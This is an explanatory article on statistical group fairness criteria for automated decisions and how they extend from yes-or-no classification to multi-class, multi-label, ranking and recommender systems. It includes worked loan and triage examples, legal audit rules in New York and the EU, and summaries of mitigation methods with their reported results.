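# Group fairness in multi-label classification, ranking and recommender systems

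## Group fairness for yes-or-no decisions, and why research began there

Group fairness is a family of statistical conditions on automated systems that make decisions about people, or make predictions that others use to decide. Each condition requires some rate or average to be equal across groups defined by a sensitive attribute, such as sex or ethnicity. Individual fairness, the main alternative, requires that similar people be treated similarly.

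Researchers designed the best-known group fairness conditions for systems that give each person a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to grant a loan or invite an applicant. Many other systems assign people one of several grades, attach any number of labels to a person, rank applicants, or recommend a separate list of items to each user. Some of the conditions apply to these outputs almost unchanged, while others have several competing versions or no longer make sense.

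### The standard criteria

The conditions involve three quantities. Y is the true label, which the system is meant to predict. For a loan, Y = 1 if the applicant would repay and Y = 0 if not. Ŷ is the system's prediction, and in the simplest case also the decision, with Ŷ = 1 for approval. A is the applicant's group. Many systems first compute a score R and then approve everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of group a that the system approves.

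- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group a. The bank approves equal shares of women and men, whatever their true labels.
- Equalized odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) is the same for every group, both for y = 1 and for y = 0. Women and men who would repay have the same chance of approval (the true positive rate), and so do women and men who would default (the false positive rate).
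- Equal opportunity: the same equality, but only for y = 1, the people whose true label is the favourable one.
- Calibration within groups: P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) is the same in every group, for each score r. A given score means the same chance of repayment for a woman as for a man.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they saw two faults in demographic parity. First, a bank can satisfy demographic parity by approving the same percentage of each group, even if it chooses borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. This can happen unintentionally when the training data include few examples from the second group. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor, because approving exactly the people who would repay means approving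 a different percentage of each group. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds.

An auditor can check demographic parity without knowing anybody's true label, which is a practical advantage. The other criteria depend on Y and are only as reliable as Y. If Y is a supervisor's rating, a system can have identical error rates in both groups and still reproduce the supervisor's prejudice. Datasets that could expose this need both a biased and a less biased label for the same people, and they are rare. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024), a benchmark for comparing fairness methods, uses one that records both human guesses at the school results of 856 pupils and their actual results.

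All four criteria are also limited because they depend only on how Y, A and the prediction vary together. Hardt and colleagues built two cases in which these statistics are identical, so no such criterion can tell them apart. In the first, the most accurate score uses group membership itself, or a stand-in for it such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the second, it uses income, which affects repayment directly and happens to differ between groups. Most people would judge the two scores differently.

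### A loan example

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a loan, and 60 of the women and 40 of the men would repay it. These shares, 60% and 40%, are the groups' base rates. The bank's system decides as follows.

| Women | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 48 | 12 |
| Would default | 12 | 28 |

| Men | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 32 | 8 |
| Would default | 18 | 42 |

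(A real auditor could seldom fill in the right-hand columns, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay.)

Equalized odds holds exactly. The system approves 48 of the 60 women who would repay and 32 of the 40 men who would, which is 80% in both cases. It also approves 12 of the 40 women who would default and 18 of the 60 men who would, which is 30% in both cases. Demographic parity fails because the system approves 60 of the 100 women but only 50 of the 100 men. Calibration fails too, because 80% of the approved women repay, compared with 64% of the approved men. The refused applicants also differ, since 30% of the women would have repaid, compared with 16% of the men.

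Both failures result from the difference in base rates. A group's approval rate is its true positive rate times its base rate p, plus its false positive rate times 1 − p. If two groups have the same true and false positive rates, their approval rates differ by (true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in base rates), which here is 0.5 × 0.2, or ten percentage points. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the system approves good and bad risks at the same rate, which would mean its decisions don't distinguish between them.

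The bank could try to achieve demographic parity by approving ten more men, but equalized odds would no longer hold. Only eight of the 50 refused men would repay. If the ten included all eight, the true positive rate for men would rise to 100%, against 80% for women. If the bank picked the ten at random from the refused men, fewer than two of them would repay on average, and the false positive rate for men would rise to about 44%.

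For calibration, the link is an equation that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived from the same kind of table. Writing PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of approved people who repay, it reads:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate

If the bank wants approved men to have the same 80% chance of repaying as approved women, and keeps the men's true positive rate at 80%, the equation gives men a false positive rate of 0.67 × 0.25 × 0.8, or about 13%. The bank then approves eight men who would default instead of 18. The women's false positive rate stays at 30%, so a man who would default is now less than half as likely to get a loan as a woman who would default.

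Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the general result for scores. Their version of calibration is slightly stricter, since a score of 0.7 must mean that 70% of the people who receive it have Y = 1, in each group separately. They also required a counterpart of equalized odds, in which people with Y = 1 have the same average score in both groups, and so do people with Y = 0. These conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. To see why, let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of people with Y = 0, and z the average score of people with Y = 1. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so (1 − p)x + pz = p. For the women this gives z = 1 − 0.67x, and for the men z = 1 − 1.5x. Both equations hold only at x = 0 and z = 1, which is perfect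 prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that satisfying all the conditions approximately requires data close to one of the two special cases.

These results became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. The tool's developer answered that a high-risk label predicted reoffending equally well in both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from ProPublica's data and found both statements correct. The base rates were 51% for Black and 39% for white defendants, so the error rates have to differ at any cut-off where the label is equally predictive. Statistics cannot settle which equality matters more. Chouldechova set demographic parity aside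 as hard to justify for predicting crime, but granted that it suits hiring and admissions, where law or policy may require equal proportions.

### Outputs other than yes or no

Multi-class classification assigns each person to exactly one of three or more classes. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) lists credit tiers, triage levels and academic results as legally relevant cases. The classes may be ordered, as credit tiers are, or unordered.

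In multi-label classification, each person can get any number of labels. *SimFair* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who applies for several positions and receives a separate decision on each. The combination of labels a person gets is their label set, and ten labels allow 1,024 sets. The labels tend to be correlated, since people apply for positions that call for similar skills.

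A ranking puts people or items in order. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022) argue in *Fairness in Ranking* that the crucial difference from classification is that one person can move up a ranking only if another moves down, whereas a classifier can judge each person separately.

A recommender system ranks items for each user according to that user's inferred interests. Fairness then concerns both the users who receive the rankings and the providers of the ranked items, such as sellers, artists or job applicants. On the users' side, Kleinberg and colleagues ask whether a woman interested in professional football has the same chance of seeing a football advertisement as an equally interested man.

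In rankings and recommendations, relevance takes the place of the true label. Relevance is how well an item meets the need of the person searching. It usually comes in degrees, and a system has only an estimate of it. When the items are people, it is usually called merit. Position bias is the tendency of viewers to look more at items higher in the list. Researchers roughly approximate the attention each position attracts with a weight that decreases down the list. A common weight for position i is 1/log₂(i + 1), which gives 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43 for the first four positions. This formula is a convention, and real viewers may lose interest faster or more slowly. Zehlike and colleagues note that the base of the logarithm is an empirical matter.

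Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) uses these weights to measure how useful a ranking is. It multiplies each item's relevance by the weight of its position and adds up the results. Zehlike and colleagues work through an example with eight college applicants, of whom the top four get interviews.

| Position | Weight | Applicant | Score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | man | 14 | 14.0 |
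| 2 | 0.63 | man | 12 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 0.50 | woman | 11 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 0.43 | man | 10 | 4.3 |

The plain sum of the scores is 47 and the DCG is 31.4. Half the applicants are women, so an admissions officer who wants equal numbers might replace the man in fourth place with the next woman, whose score is 8. The DCG drops to 30.5. Suppose the officer also swaps the applicants in second and third place. The women now rank second and fourth instead of third and fourth, so their combined position weight rises from 0.93 to 1.06, and the DCG falls by about another 0.1. The same four people still get interviews, so the criteria in their yes-or-no form, which depend only on who is selected, are unaffected by the swap.

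### How far research has concentrated on binary classification

Defrance and colleagues state that fairness research has focused mainly on binary classification. They add that fairness definitions almost always assume firm decisions, even though a human decision-maker often sees the score. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) gathered 341 publications on methods for reducing bias, 324 of them with experiments, and found that most worked with two groups and two labels. They cite two papers as examples of measuring fairness on multi-class predictions.

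Such surveys are weaker evidence than they seem, because their searches could not have found work on rankings. Hort and colleagues admitted only papers on classification from tabular data, and *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) was limited to binary classification, as its title indicates. There is a great deal of work on rankings. The survey by Zehlike and colleagues runs to 72 pages and draws on data management, algorithms, information retrieval (the study of search engines) and recommender systems. Conferences in these fields held tutorials on fair ranking in 2019 and 2020. Zehlike and colleagues still describe research on fair machine learning as having centred on classification and prediction, which suggests that ranking developed its own literature in other venues. On some problems, research on ranking has lagged behind research on classification.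 *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (2025) deals with searches in which the groups of the people ranked are unknown, and reports that this situation has received less attention for rankings than for classifiers.

Multi-class classification has been studied less. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, found very few studies on reducing bias in multi-class classification and describe four earlier approaches. Multi-label classification has been studied least. Liu and colleagues, who proposed some of the first fairness definitions for it, wrote in 2023 that they had found no existing work that directly defined fairness for multi-label outputs.

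### Why the yes-or-no case came first

One explanation is that yes-or-no decisions have a clear favourable outcome. A loan applicant wants approval, whereas it is unclear which of five school tracks or leadership styles is the good one. This explains why research on decisions with more than two outcomes lacked equal opportunity, which by definition needs a favourable label, but not why it neglected the other criteria, which don't need one. Hardt and colleagues defined equalized odds for labels "taking values in any space" but concentrated on the binary case, which they thought already contained the main conceptual and technical difficulties. Boubekraoui and colleagues drop the favourable class and require equality for every class at once. With two classes, their conditions reduce to the familiar ones, because equal approval rates imply equal refusal rates.

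A better explanation is that binary decisions take few numbers to describe. In the binary case, a true positive rate and a false positive rate fully describe how a group's predictions depend on its true labels. With K classes, each true class can lead to K predictions whose shares add up to one, so a group needs K(K − 1) rates, which is six for three classes and 20 for five. If every label set is treated as a class, five labels allow 32 sets and hence 992 rates per group, most of which an auditor would have to estimate from a handful of people or from none. Liu and colleagues met this problem in practice, since most label sets occur in few records and averages over so few people are unstable or undefined. One way around it is to reduce many classes to two, which has its own drawbacks.

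The binary case also has an easy remedy. Hardt and colleagues start from a score, leave the trained model unchanged and give each group its own threshold. As the threshold moves, a group's false and true positive rates trace a curve. For equal opportunity, the bank picks the point on each curve with the same true positive rate, and one threshold per group is enough. For equalized odds, it has to reach the same pair of rates in both groups. Where the curves do not meet at a useful point, the bank sets two thresholds for a group and decides at random, with a set probability, for applicants whose scores lie between them. The result is only as accurate as the score is for the worst-predicted group, which gives the bank a reason to collect better data on that group. With three unordered classes, there is no single threshold to adjust. In a ranking, a bonus for one group pushes others down, so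 the effect on any one person depends on who else is in the list.

How much this convenience shaped the field is less certain, because researchers mostly chose other methods over adjusting outputs after training (post-processing). Hort and colleagues counted 56 publications that used post-processing, 212 that changed the training itself (in-processing) and 123 that changed the training data, with some papers in more than one category. Yet Defrance and colleagues cite a result by Cruz and Hardt that neither of the other two approaches ever achieves a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than group thresholds on the best available classifiers.

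Shared test data did more to keep research focused on yes-or-no decisions. Of the 324 experimental publications that Hort and colleagues examined, 77% used the Adult dataset and 51% used COMPAS. The average paper used 2.7 datasets. Adult holds records from the 1994 US census, labeled by whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) describes the COMPAS data as covering defendants from Broward County, Florida, labeled by whether they reoffended within two years. Anyone who wanted to compare a new method with older ones had to use these yes-or-no labels.

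Yet the labels were binary by choice. Income, for example, is an amount that was split into two classes at 50,000 dollars. Hort and colleagues cite work by Ding and colleagues which found that the measured fairness of a model on such data changes with the threshold. When Defrance and colleagues moved to newer census data, with up to 3.2 million people per task, all five tasks were still binary. The benchmarks are therefore as much a result of the habit of using binary labels as a cause of it, and once they existed, they made the habit harder to change.

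### Selection rates in law

The last explanation is legal. In the United States, tests for discrimination in hiring compare selection rates, the share of each group that an employer selects. Under the 80% rule, one group's rate should not fall below 80% of another's. According to Hardt and colleagues, Feldman and colleagues turned this rule into a fairness condition for classifiers. The condition is looser than demographic parity. In the loan example, men's approval rate is 50/60, or 83%, of women's, so the bank passes. The rule ignores true labels, so it can explain interest in demographic parity but not in equalized odds. Publication counts partly fit this explanation. Among the publications that Hort and colleagues surveyed, 136 measured the difference in approval rates and 60 measured their ratio, compared with 91 for equal opportunity and 51 for equalized odds. But demographic parity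 is also the easiest of the criteria to compute, so its lead is weak evidence of legal influence.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the nation. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor of a tool that selects candidates calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The rules require the employer to publish the results but don't set a passing ratio.

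In the department's worked example, men have a selection rate of 48% and women 47%, a ratio of 0.979. The lowest ratio among the combined groups is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selected seven out of 17. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Because finer groups contain fewer people, their ratios can change a lot with a single decision, and auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

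Many tools produce a score rather than a decision. The department's first draft required auditors to compare the groups' average scores. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the second draft replaced the average with the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. The final rule kept this measure. In its example of a "culture fit" score, 54.3% of 92 men and 44.7% of 76 women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.82. The rule therefore converts a continuous score into a yes-or-no output, using a cut-off that may be unrelated to which applicants the employer invites.

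Splitting a ranking at the median into yes and no can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose 50 men and 50 women are ranked by score, with men in places 1 to 25 and women in places 26 to 50. Half of each group lies above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00, but an employer who interviews the top 20 will see no women. Comparing the groups' average scores could have revealed such a gap, though a few extreme scores can shift an average.

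The rules also cover some decisions with more than two outcomes. When a tool sorts candidates into groups, such as leadership styles, the auditor has to repeat the calculation for each group, which amounts to demographic parity for each class. A tool that produces a ranking can also fall under the law, and the rules give the example of a list ordered by how well cover letters match a job description. But they contain no calculation for rankings, so an auditor has to use the scores that determine the order, if there are any, or look at who was selected from the list.

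The law's practical effect is also in doubt. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). At the federal level, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports a June 2026 memo arguing that enforcement based on unequal effects contradicts the main US statute on employment discrimination. The use of selection-rate comparisons in federal enforcement is therefore contested.

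European law sets no such formula. Grazioso and colleagues explain that indirect discrimination in the EU occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification, and that courts decide what counts as particular. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and take appropriate measures, but it does not specify how to measure bias. Providers and the bodies that write technical standards therefore have to choose the criterion.

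These obligations do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. These include systems for employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For systems built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The amendment, European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the delay. It also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This change is relevant to every criterion described here, because computing any of them requires knowing, or at least estimating, who belongs to which group.

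## Several classes, one answer per person

Two of the standard criteria carry over directly to multi-class classification, such as a hospital's sorting of patients into routine, urgent and emergency cases:

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = k | A = a) is the same for every group a, for each class k. The hospital labels equal shares of women and men as routine, equal shares as urgent and equal shares as emergencies.
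- Equalized odds: P(Ŷ = k | Y = j, A = a) is the same for every group a, for each true class j and each predicted class k. Among patients who are truly urgent, women and men have the same chance of each of the three labels, and the same holds for routine and emergency patients.

A confusion matrix lists these last probabilities in a table, with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Equalized odds requires each cell to have the same value in every group's matrix. Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2022) define the criterion this way in *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification*.

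In the strict extension of calibration to several classes, people labelled urgent must have the same chances of truly being routine, urgent or an emergency in every group. Grazioso and colleagues propose a looser form, in which each label only has to be correct equally often in every group.

### Equal opportunity without a favourable class

Equal opportunity requires a favourable label. Triage has none, because an emergency label brings faster treatment to a patient who needs it but pointless tests to one who does not. In *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, Dentcheva and Tian (2026) note that even the terms "true positive" and "false positive" have no direct meaning with several classes. Ordered classes, such as credit tiers, help only partly, because equal opportunity can still be defined in more than one way. A bank could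 require that applicants who deserve the top tier are equally likely to get it across groups, or that applicants who deserve any given tier are equally likely across groups to get at least that tier.

Researchers have mostly required equal recall instead. Recall is the share of a class's true members whom the system assigns to that class, and for each class it must be the same in every group. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, call this condition equal opportunity. The name is misleading because, with two classes, equal recall means equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates, which is the full equalized odds condition. Grazioso and colleagues therefore call it diagonal equality, after the diagonal of the confusion matrix, where correct predictions lie.

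Equal recall doesn't account for which wrong class people are put in. Suppose a bank sorts applicants into prime, subprime and reject, and half of the truly subprime applicants in each of two groups get the right tier. In one group, the bank wrongly rejects 15% of the truly subprime applicants and upgrades 35%. In the other, it rejects 45% and upgrades 5%. Recall for the subprime tier is equal, but the errors harm the second group far more.

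Off-diagonal equality, also from Grazioso and colleagues, would detect this because it requires each kind of error to be equally common in every group. They present it as a relaxation of equalized odds but also prove that exact off-diagonal equality is equivalent to equalized odds. Each row of a confusion matrix adds up to 100%, so equal errors leave equal shares of correct predictions. The condition is weaker only when an auditor tolerates small gaps. With three classes and a tolerance of five percentage points for each error, recall for a class can still differ by ten points between groups.

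The crudest condition is equal overall error, which requires the system to be wrong about the same share of each group. The mistakes themselves can still be very different. A triage system could be 85% accurate in two groups when all its errors in one group are routine patients labelled urgent and all its errors in the other are emergencies labelled routine. Equalized odds guarantees equal accuracy only if the groups have the same mix of true classes, although Grazioso and colleagues describe it as strictly stronger. In the earlier loan example, equalized odds held exactly, yet the bank's decisions were right for 76 of the 100 women and 74 of the 100 men.

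### Checking one class against all the rest

An auditor can avoid new definitions by applying a binary criterion to each class in turn, with all the other classes merged into "the rest". Dentcheva and Tian list this among the standard approaches, and report that some researchers then take the largest gap between groups while others take an average.

Reducing the classes to yes-or-no questions lets existing software and legal tests be used unchanged, and a question such as "emergency or not?" is easy to explain. For demographic parity, checking every class this way loses nothing, because the separate conditions together are the multi-class definition.

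Grazioso and colleagues argue that merging classes distorts the result, and tested this on the Adult census data. Real multi-class datasets for fairness research are scarce, so they split people with incomes of up to 50,000 dollars into two classes by education and kept higher earners as the third. They removed income and education from the inputs and trained random forests, which combine many decision trees. They measured the gaps between women and men in three ways. The first used all three classes. The second used the same model but merged its predictions afterwards. The third merged the true labels first and trained a separate yes-or-no model for each class. All scores are averages over ten rounds of training and testing.

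| Class checked | Demographic parity gap, merged after training | Demographic parity gap, yes-or-no model | Equalized odds gap, merged after training | Equalized odds gap, yes-or-no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower income, less education | 0.0487 | 0.0236 | 0.0914 | 0.0696 |
| Lower income, more education | 0.3228 | 0.3449 | 0.3342 | 0.3361 |
| Higher income | 0.2741 | 0.2611 | 0.1778 | 0.1564 |
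| All three classes | 0.3228 | – | 0.3342 | – |

An auditor who checked only the first class would report a demographic parity gap of five points, or two with the yes-or-no model, when the largest gap is 32. Grazioso and colleagues conclude that one-against-the-rest checks are unreliable for audits. For demographic parity, their numbers support only the narrower conclusion that checking a single class can miss the largest gap. The three-class score is by definition the largest of the single-class gaps, and checking the second class gives the same 0.3228.

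The three gaps are also linked, because the shares of the three classes add up to 100% within each sex. A surplus in one class has to be offset in the others. Here one sex receives the second label 32 points more often, and the other receives the remaining two labels 27 and 5 points more often. A small gap in one class is therefore not evidence that the other gaps are small.

Another drawback of training a yes-or-no model for the audit is that it is not the model in use. If the task requires three classes, the gap of 0.0236 belongs to a system that nobody would deploy.

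A second dataset covers university students who graduate, drop out or remain enrolled. When Grazioso and colleagues compared groups defined by both gender and international status, the three-class demographic parity gap was 0.4837, higher than any of the single-class gaps after training, which were 0.3922, 0.2664 and 0.4140. The difference results entirely from averaging, not from unfairness that the single-class checks missed. The three-class score averages the largest gap from each of the ten rounds, and the class with the largest gap can change from round to round. International men make up only 0.68% of the students, so each round tests a handful of them and the gaps fluctuate widely. When the comparison is by gender alone, the three-class score and the score for graduates against the rest are both 0.2345.

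For equalized odds, merging can hide real differences even if the auditor checks every class. Suppose a hospital has two groups of patients, each with 100 patients of each true class, and its system labels them as follows.

| True class | Group 1: routine / urgent / emergency | Group 2: routine / urgent / emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70 / 20 / 10 | 70 / 10 / 20 |
| Urgent | 10 / 70 / 20 | 20 / 70 / 10 |
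| Emergency | 20 / 10 / 70 | 10 / 20 / 70 |

Recall is 70% for every class in both groups. In each group, the system wrongly labels 30 of the 200 non-emergency patients (15%) as emergencies, and the false positive rate for the other two labels is also 15%. Every one-against-the-rest check therefore finds no gap. Demographic parity and equal overall error also hold. Only a comparison of the full matrices reveals that the system labels 20% of the emergencies in group 1 as routine, compared with 10% in group 2.

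It is less clear how often this happens in practice. On the Adult data, checking the second class and making the full comparison both give an equalized odds gap of 0.3342. The largest gap must therefore be in that class's recall, the only rate that merging leaves unchanged. In the student data by gender, the full comparison gives 0.1488 and the best single-class check after training gives 0.1167. Merging and averaging could both contribute to that difference, but the published scores do not show how much each contributes.

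Merging classes can also exaggerate a gap. On the Adult data, the difference in overall accuracy between the sexes rises from 0.0368 to 0.1248 when the two lower-income classes are merged, because confusing these two classes no longer counts as an error. Grazioso and colleagues point out that a provider could still use a yes-or-no assessment to formally meet the EU AI Act's duty to examine a system for bias.

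The largest gap over all cells is less reliable when there are many cells, because it is more likely that one of them shows a large gap by chance. Sabato and colleagues propose a different measure, the share of the population whom the system treats differently from a common baseline. The baseline is an unknown confusion matrix, chosen to make this share as small as possible. They can calculate the share exactly for two classes and bound it from above and below for more. They also derive bounds for when the auditor knows only how often each true and predicted class occurs in each group, as when a company keeps its classifier secret.

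### When demographic parity and equalized odds hold together

In the binary case, groups with unequal base rates can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if the predictions are unrelated to the true labels. With three or more classes, predictions that are related to the true labels can sometimes satisfy both. Suppose the true classes have these shares in two groups.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
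|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Group 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

In both groups, the classifier gives people whose true class is 1 or 2 the labels 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. For people in class 3, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Equalized odds holds because the probabilities depend only on the true class. In each group, 70% of people belong to class 1 or 2 and 30% to class 3, so the share who get label 1 is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.31. The shares for labels 2 and 3 are 0.31 and 0.38. These shares are the same in both groups, so demographic parity holds as well. The predictions still carry information because they help distinguish class 3 from the other two.

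This works because the classifier has the same prediction probabilities for the two classes on which the groups differ. Grazioso and colleagues prove the general condition. Let M be the matrix whose columns give the prediction probabilities for each true class, and let d be the difference between a group's class shares and the population's. Under equalized odds, the group's predictions differ from the population's by Md, so demographic parity requires Md = 0 for every group. In the example, the groups' shares differ by (0.3, −0.3, 0), and the first two columns of M are identical, so the product is zero. With two classes, Md = 0 for a nonzero d forces the two columns to be identical, so the predictions do not depend on the true label.

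In this exception, the classifier is right about only 52% of people in each group, and calibration fails badly. Label 1 is correct for 65% of the people who receive it in group 1 (0.5 × 0.4 / 0.31) but for only 26% in group 2. Grazioso and colleagues prove that with more classes, too, equalized odds and the strict form of calibration cannot both hold if a group's class shares differ from the population's and some label that the group receives can be given to people of every true class. They also consider the exception extremely rare in practice, because nothing in training leads a model to confuse exactly those classes on which the groups differ. A designer could produce it by merging these classes, but the system would then no longer perform the original task.

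### Adjusting a trained model

With several classes, a bonus or penalty for each combination of class and group takes the place of a separate threshold for each group. The system adds the adjustments for a person's group to that person's estimated class probabilities and chooses the class with the highest total.

An influential earlier method by Alghamdi and colleagues (2022) uses information projection instead. Among all classifiers that satisfy the fairness constraints, it looks for the one whose predicted probabilities are closest to the trained model's. Dentcheva and Tian say it covers demographic parity, equalized odds and equal overall accuracy for several classes and groups. Grazioso and colleagues add that it limits each group's relative deviation from the population average.

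Zhang and colleagues look directly for the most accurate classifier that meets the constraints. Their post-processing method has five steps:

1. Train a model that estimates each person's probability of belonging to each class.
2. Train a second model that estimates which group a person belongs to, so that the finished system does not need to be told.
3. Choose a criterion and a tolerance. For demographic parity, the tolerance is the most that a group's share of any label may differ from the population's share.
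4. Search for the adjustments that give the highest accuracy within this tolerance. A small smoothing term makes the search easier, because the problem then has no false optima and standard methods solve it quickly.
5. Add the adjustments to each person's class probabilities and assign the class with the highest total.

For demographic parity, the adjusted score of class i for a person with features x is

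ηᵢ(x) + Σₐ λᵢₐ (1 − pₐ(x)/ωₐ)

Here ηᵢ(x) is the probability of class i, pₐ(x) is the probability that the person belongs to group a, and ωₐ is that group's share of the population. The search in step 4 sets λᵢₐ. Suppose half the population are men, λ is 0.1 for class 1 and men, and every other λ is zero. For a person with class probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 who is 80% likely to be a man, the adjustment to class 1 is 0.1 × (1 − 0.8/0.5) = −0.06. This lowers the class 1 score to 0.34, so the system assigns class 2. Someone with the same class probabilities who is only 20% likely to be a man gets 0.06 added and stays in class 1. If everyone's sex is recorded, each man's class 1 score falls by 0.1 and each woman's rises by 0.1. If sex has to be estimated, a woman whose features resemble those of most men has her score lowered too.

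Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance above zero, the best classifier of this form is at least as accurate as any other classifier within the limits, though it may have to choose at random between tied classes. The proof covers demographic parity, equal recall and equalized odds. It requires only that some classifier satisfy the criterion exactly, and a classifier that gives everyone the same label always satisfies it. Earlier proofs also assumed that scores vary continuously, which can fail when many people have identical features.

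The theorem assumes that the true probabilities are known. For real systems, Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss in accuracy and the excess unfairness shrink as the sample grows and the two models improve. A bank cannot tell from this result how far its own system is from the optimum, especially if its data make group membership hard to estimate.

They tested the method on Adult, which has two classes, and on three datasets with at least four: Brazilian school examinations, newer US census data on income, and photographs of celebrities. They compared each method's accuracy at different levels of unfairness. Overall, the new method balanced accuracy and fairness better than three others that adjust a trained model, including that of Alghamdi and colleagues.

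### Building fairness into training

The generalised exponentiated gradient method of Boubekraoui and colleagues changes how a model learns. It extends a method for yes-or-no decisions that Agarwal and colleagues published in 2018. One part of the algorithm, the learner, trains classifiers, and another, the auditor, sets penalties for unfairness.

1. Express the criterion as inequalities. For demographic parity with two groups, each class needs four, because neither group's rate may lie above or below the overall rate. Three classes therefore need 12 inequalities, and equalized odds needs 36.
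2. Attach a penalty to each inequality.
3. Give every person in the training data a weight for each class, starting from +1 for the true class and −1 for the others. The penalties shift these weights. The class with the highest positive weight becomes the person's label for this round, and the size of the weights determines how much the person counts.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on the relabelled data.
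5. Raise the penalties for the inequalities that this classifier violates most.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until another round would bring little improvement.

The result is a mixture of all the classifiers trained along the way, and the system draws one of them at random for each decision. Two people with identical features can therefore get different answers.

Boubekraoui and colleagues tested versions for demographic parity, equalized odds and both together on seven multi-class datasets. The table compares ordinary logistic regression, a simple standard classifier, with the demographic parity version built on it.

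| Dataset (groups compared by) | Classes | Parity gap before | Parity gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive choice (religion) | 3 | 0.117 | 0.075 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| Crime rates of US communities (race) | 5 | 0.382 | 0.193 | 0.474 | 0.343 |
| Drug use (race) | 3 | 0.213 | 0.082 | 0.687 | 0.682 |
| Law school admission (gender) | 3 | 0.083 | 0.018 | 0.666 | 0.673 |
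| Obesity (age) | 5 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.668 | 0.687 |
| Parkinson's disease (age) | 3 | 0.214 | 0.053 | 0.473 | 0.480 |
| Wine quality (type of wine) | 4 | 0.115 | 0.057 | 0.454 | 0.459 |

The gap fell on six of the seven datasets. Boubekraoui and colleagues conclude that fairness improves without a large loss of accuracy, and the results on drug use and law school admission support this. On the crime data, however, the method halved the gap but reduced accuracy by more than a quarter. The wine result means little because some 45% of the wines belong to a single class. A model that always predicted this class would be perfectly fair and about as accurate as the logistic regression. The use of a dataset about wines rather than people is also another sign of how few suitable datasets exist.

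The evidence on equalized odds is weaker. The training constraints cover every cell of the confusion matrix, but Boubekraoui and colleagues test equalized odds with a measure that compares one class with the rest. The measure also averages the differences in true and false positive rates, so differences of opposite sign can cancel out. Their recall results are easier to interpret. On the obesity data, for example, the equalized odds version reduced the largest recall gap between age groups from 0.573 to 0.368, while accuracy fell from 0.668 to 0.648.

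They also compared their method with two earlier ones. One rebalances the training data, and the other, by Putzel and Lee (2022), changes a trained model's predictions to satisfy equalized odds. Putzel and Lee's method did worse than no correction. On the contraceptive data, accuracy dropped from 0.606 to 0.384 and the recall gap rose from 0.217 to 0.687. Because the method is designed to equalize these rates, small samples or the way it was set up may explain the result. Rebalancing did better. At least one version of the new method beat it on both fairness and predictive quality in two thirds of the comparisons that used logistic regression, but rebalancing did best with random forests.

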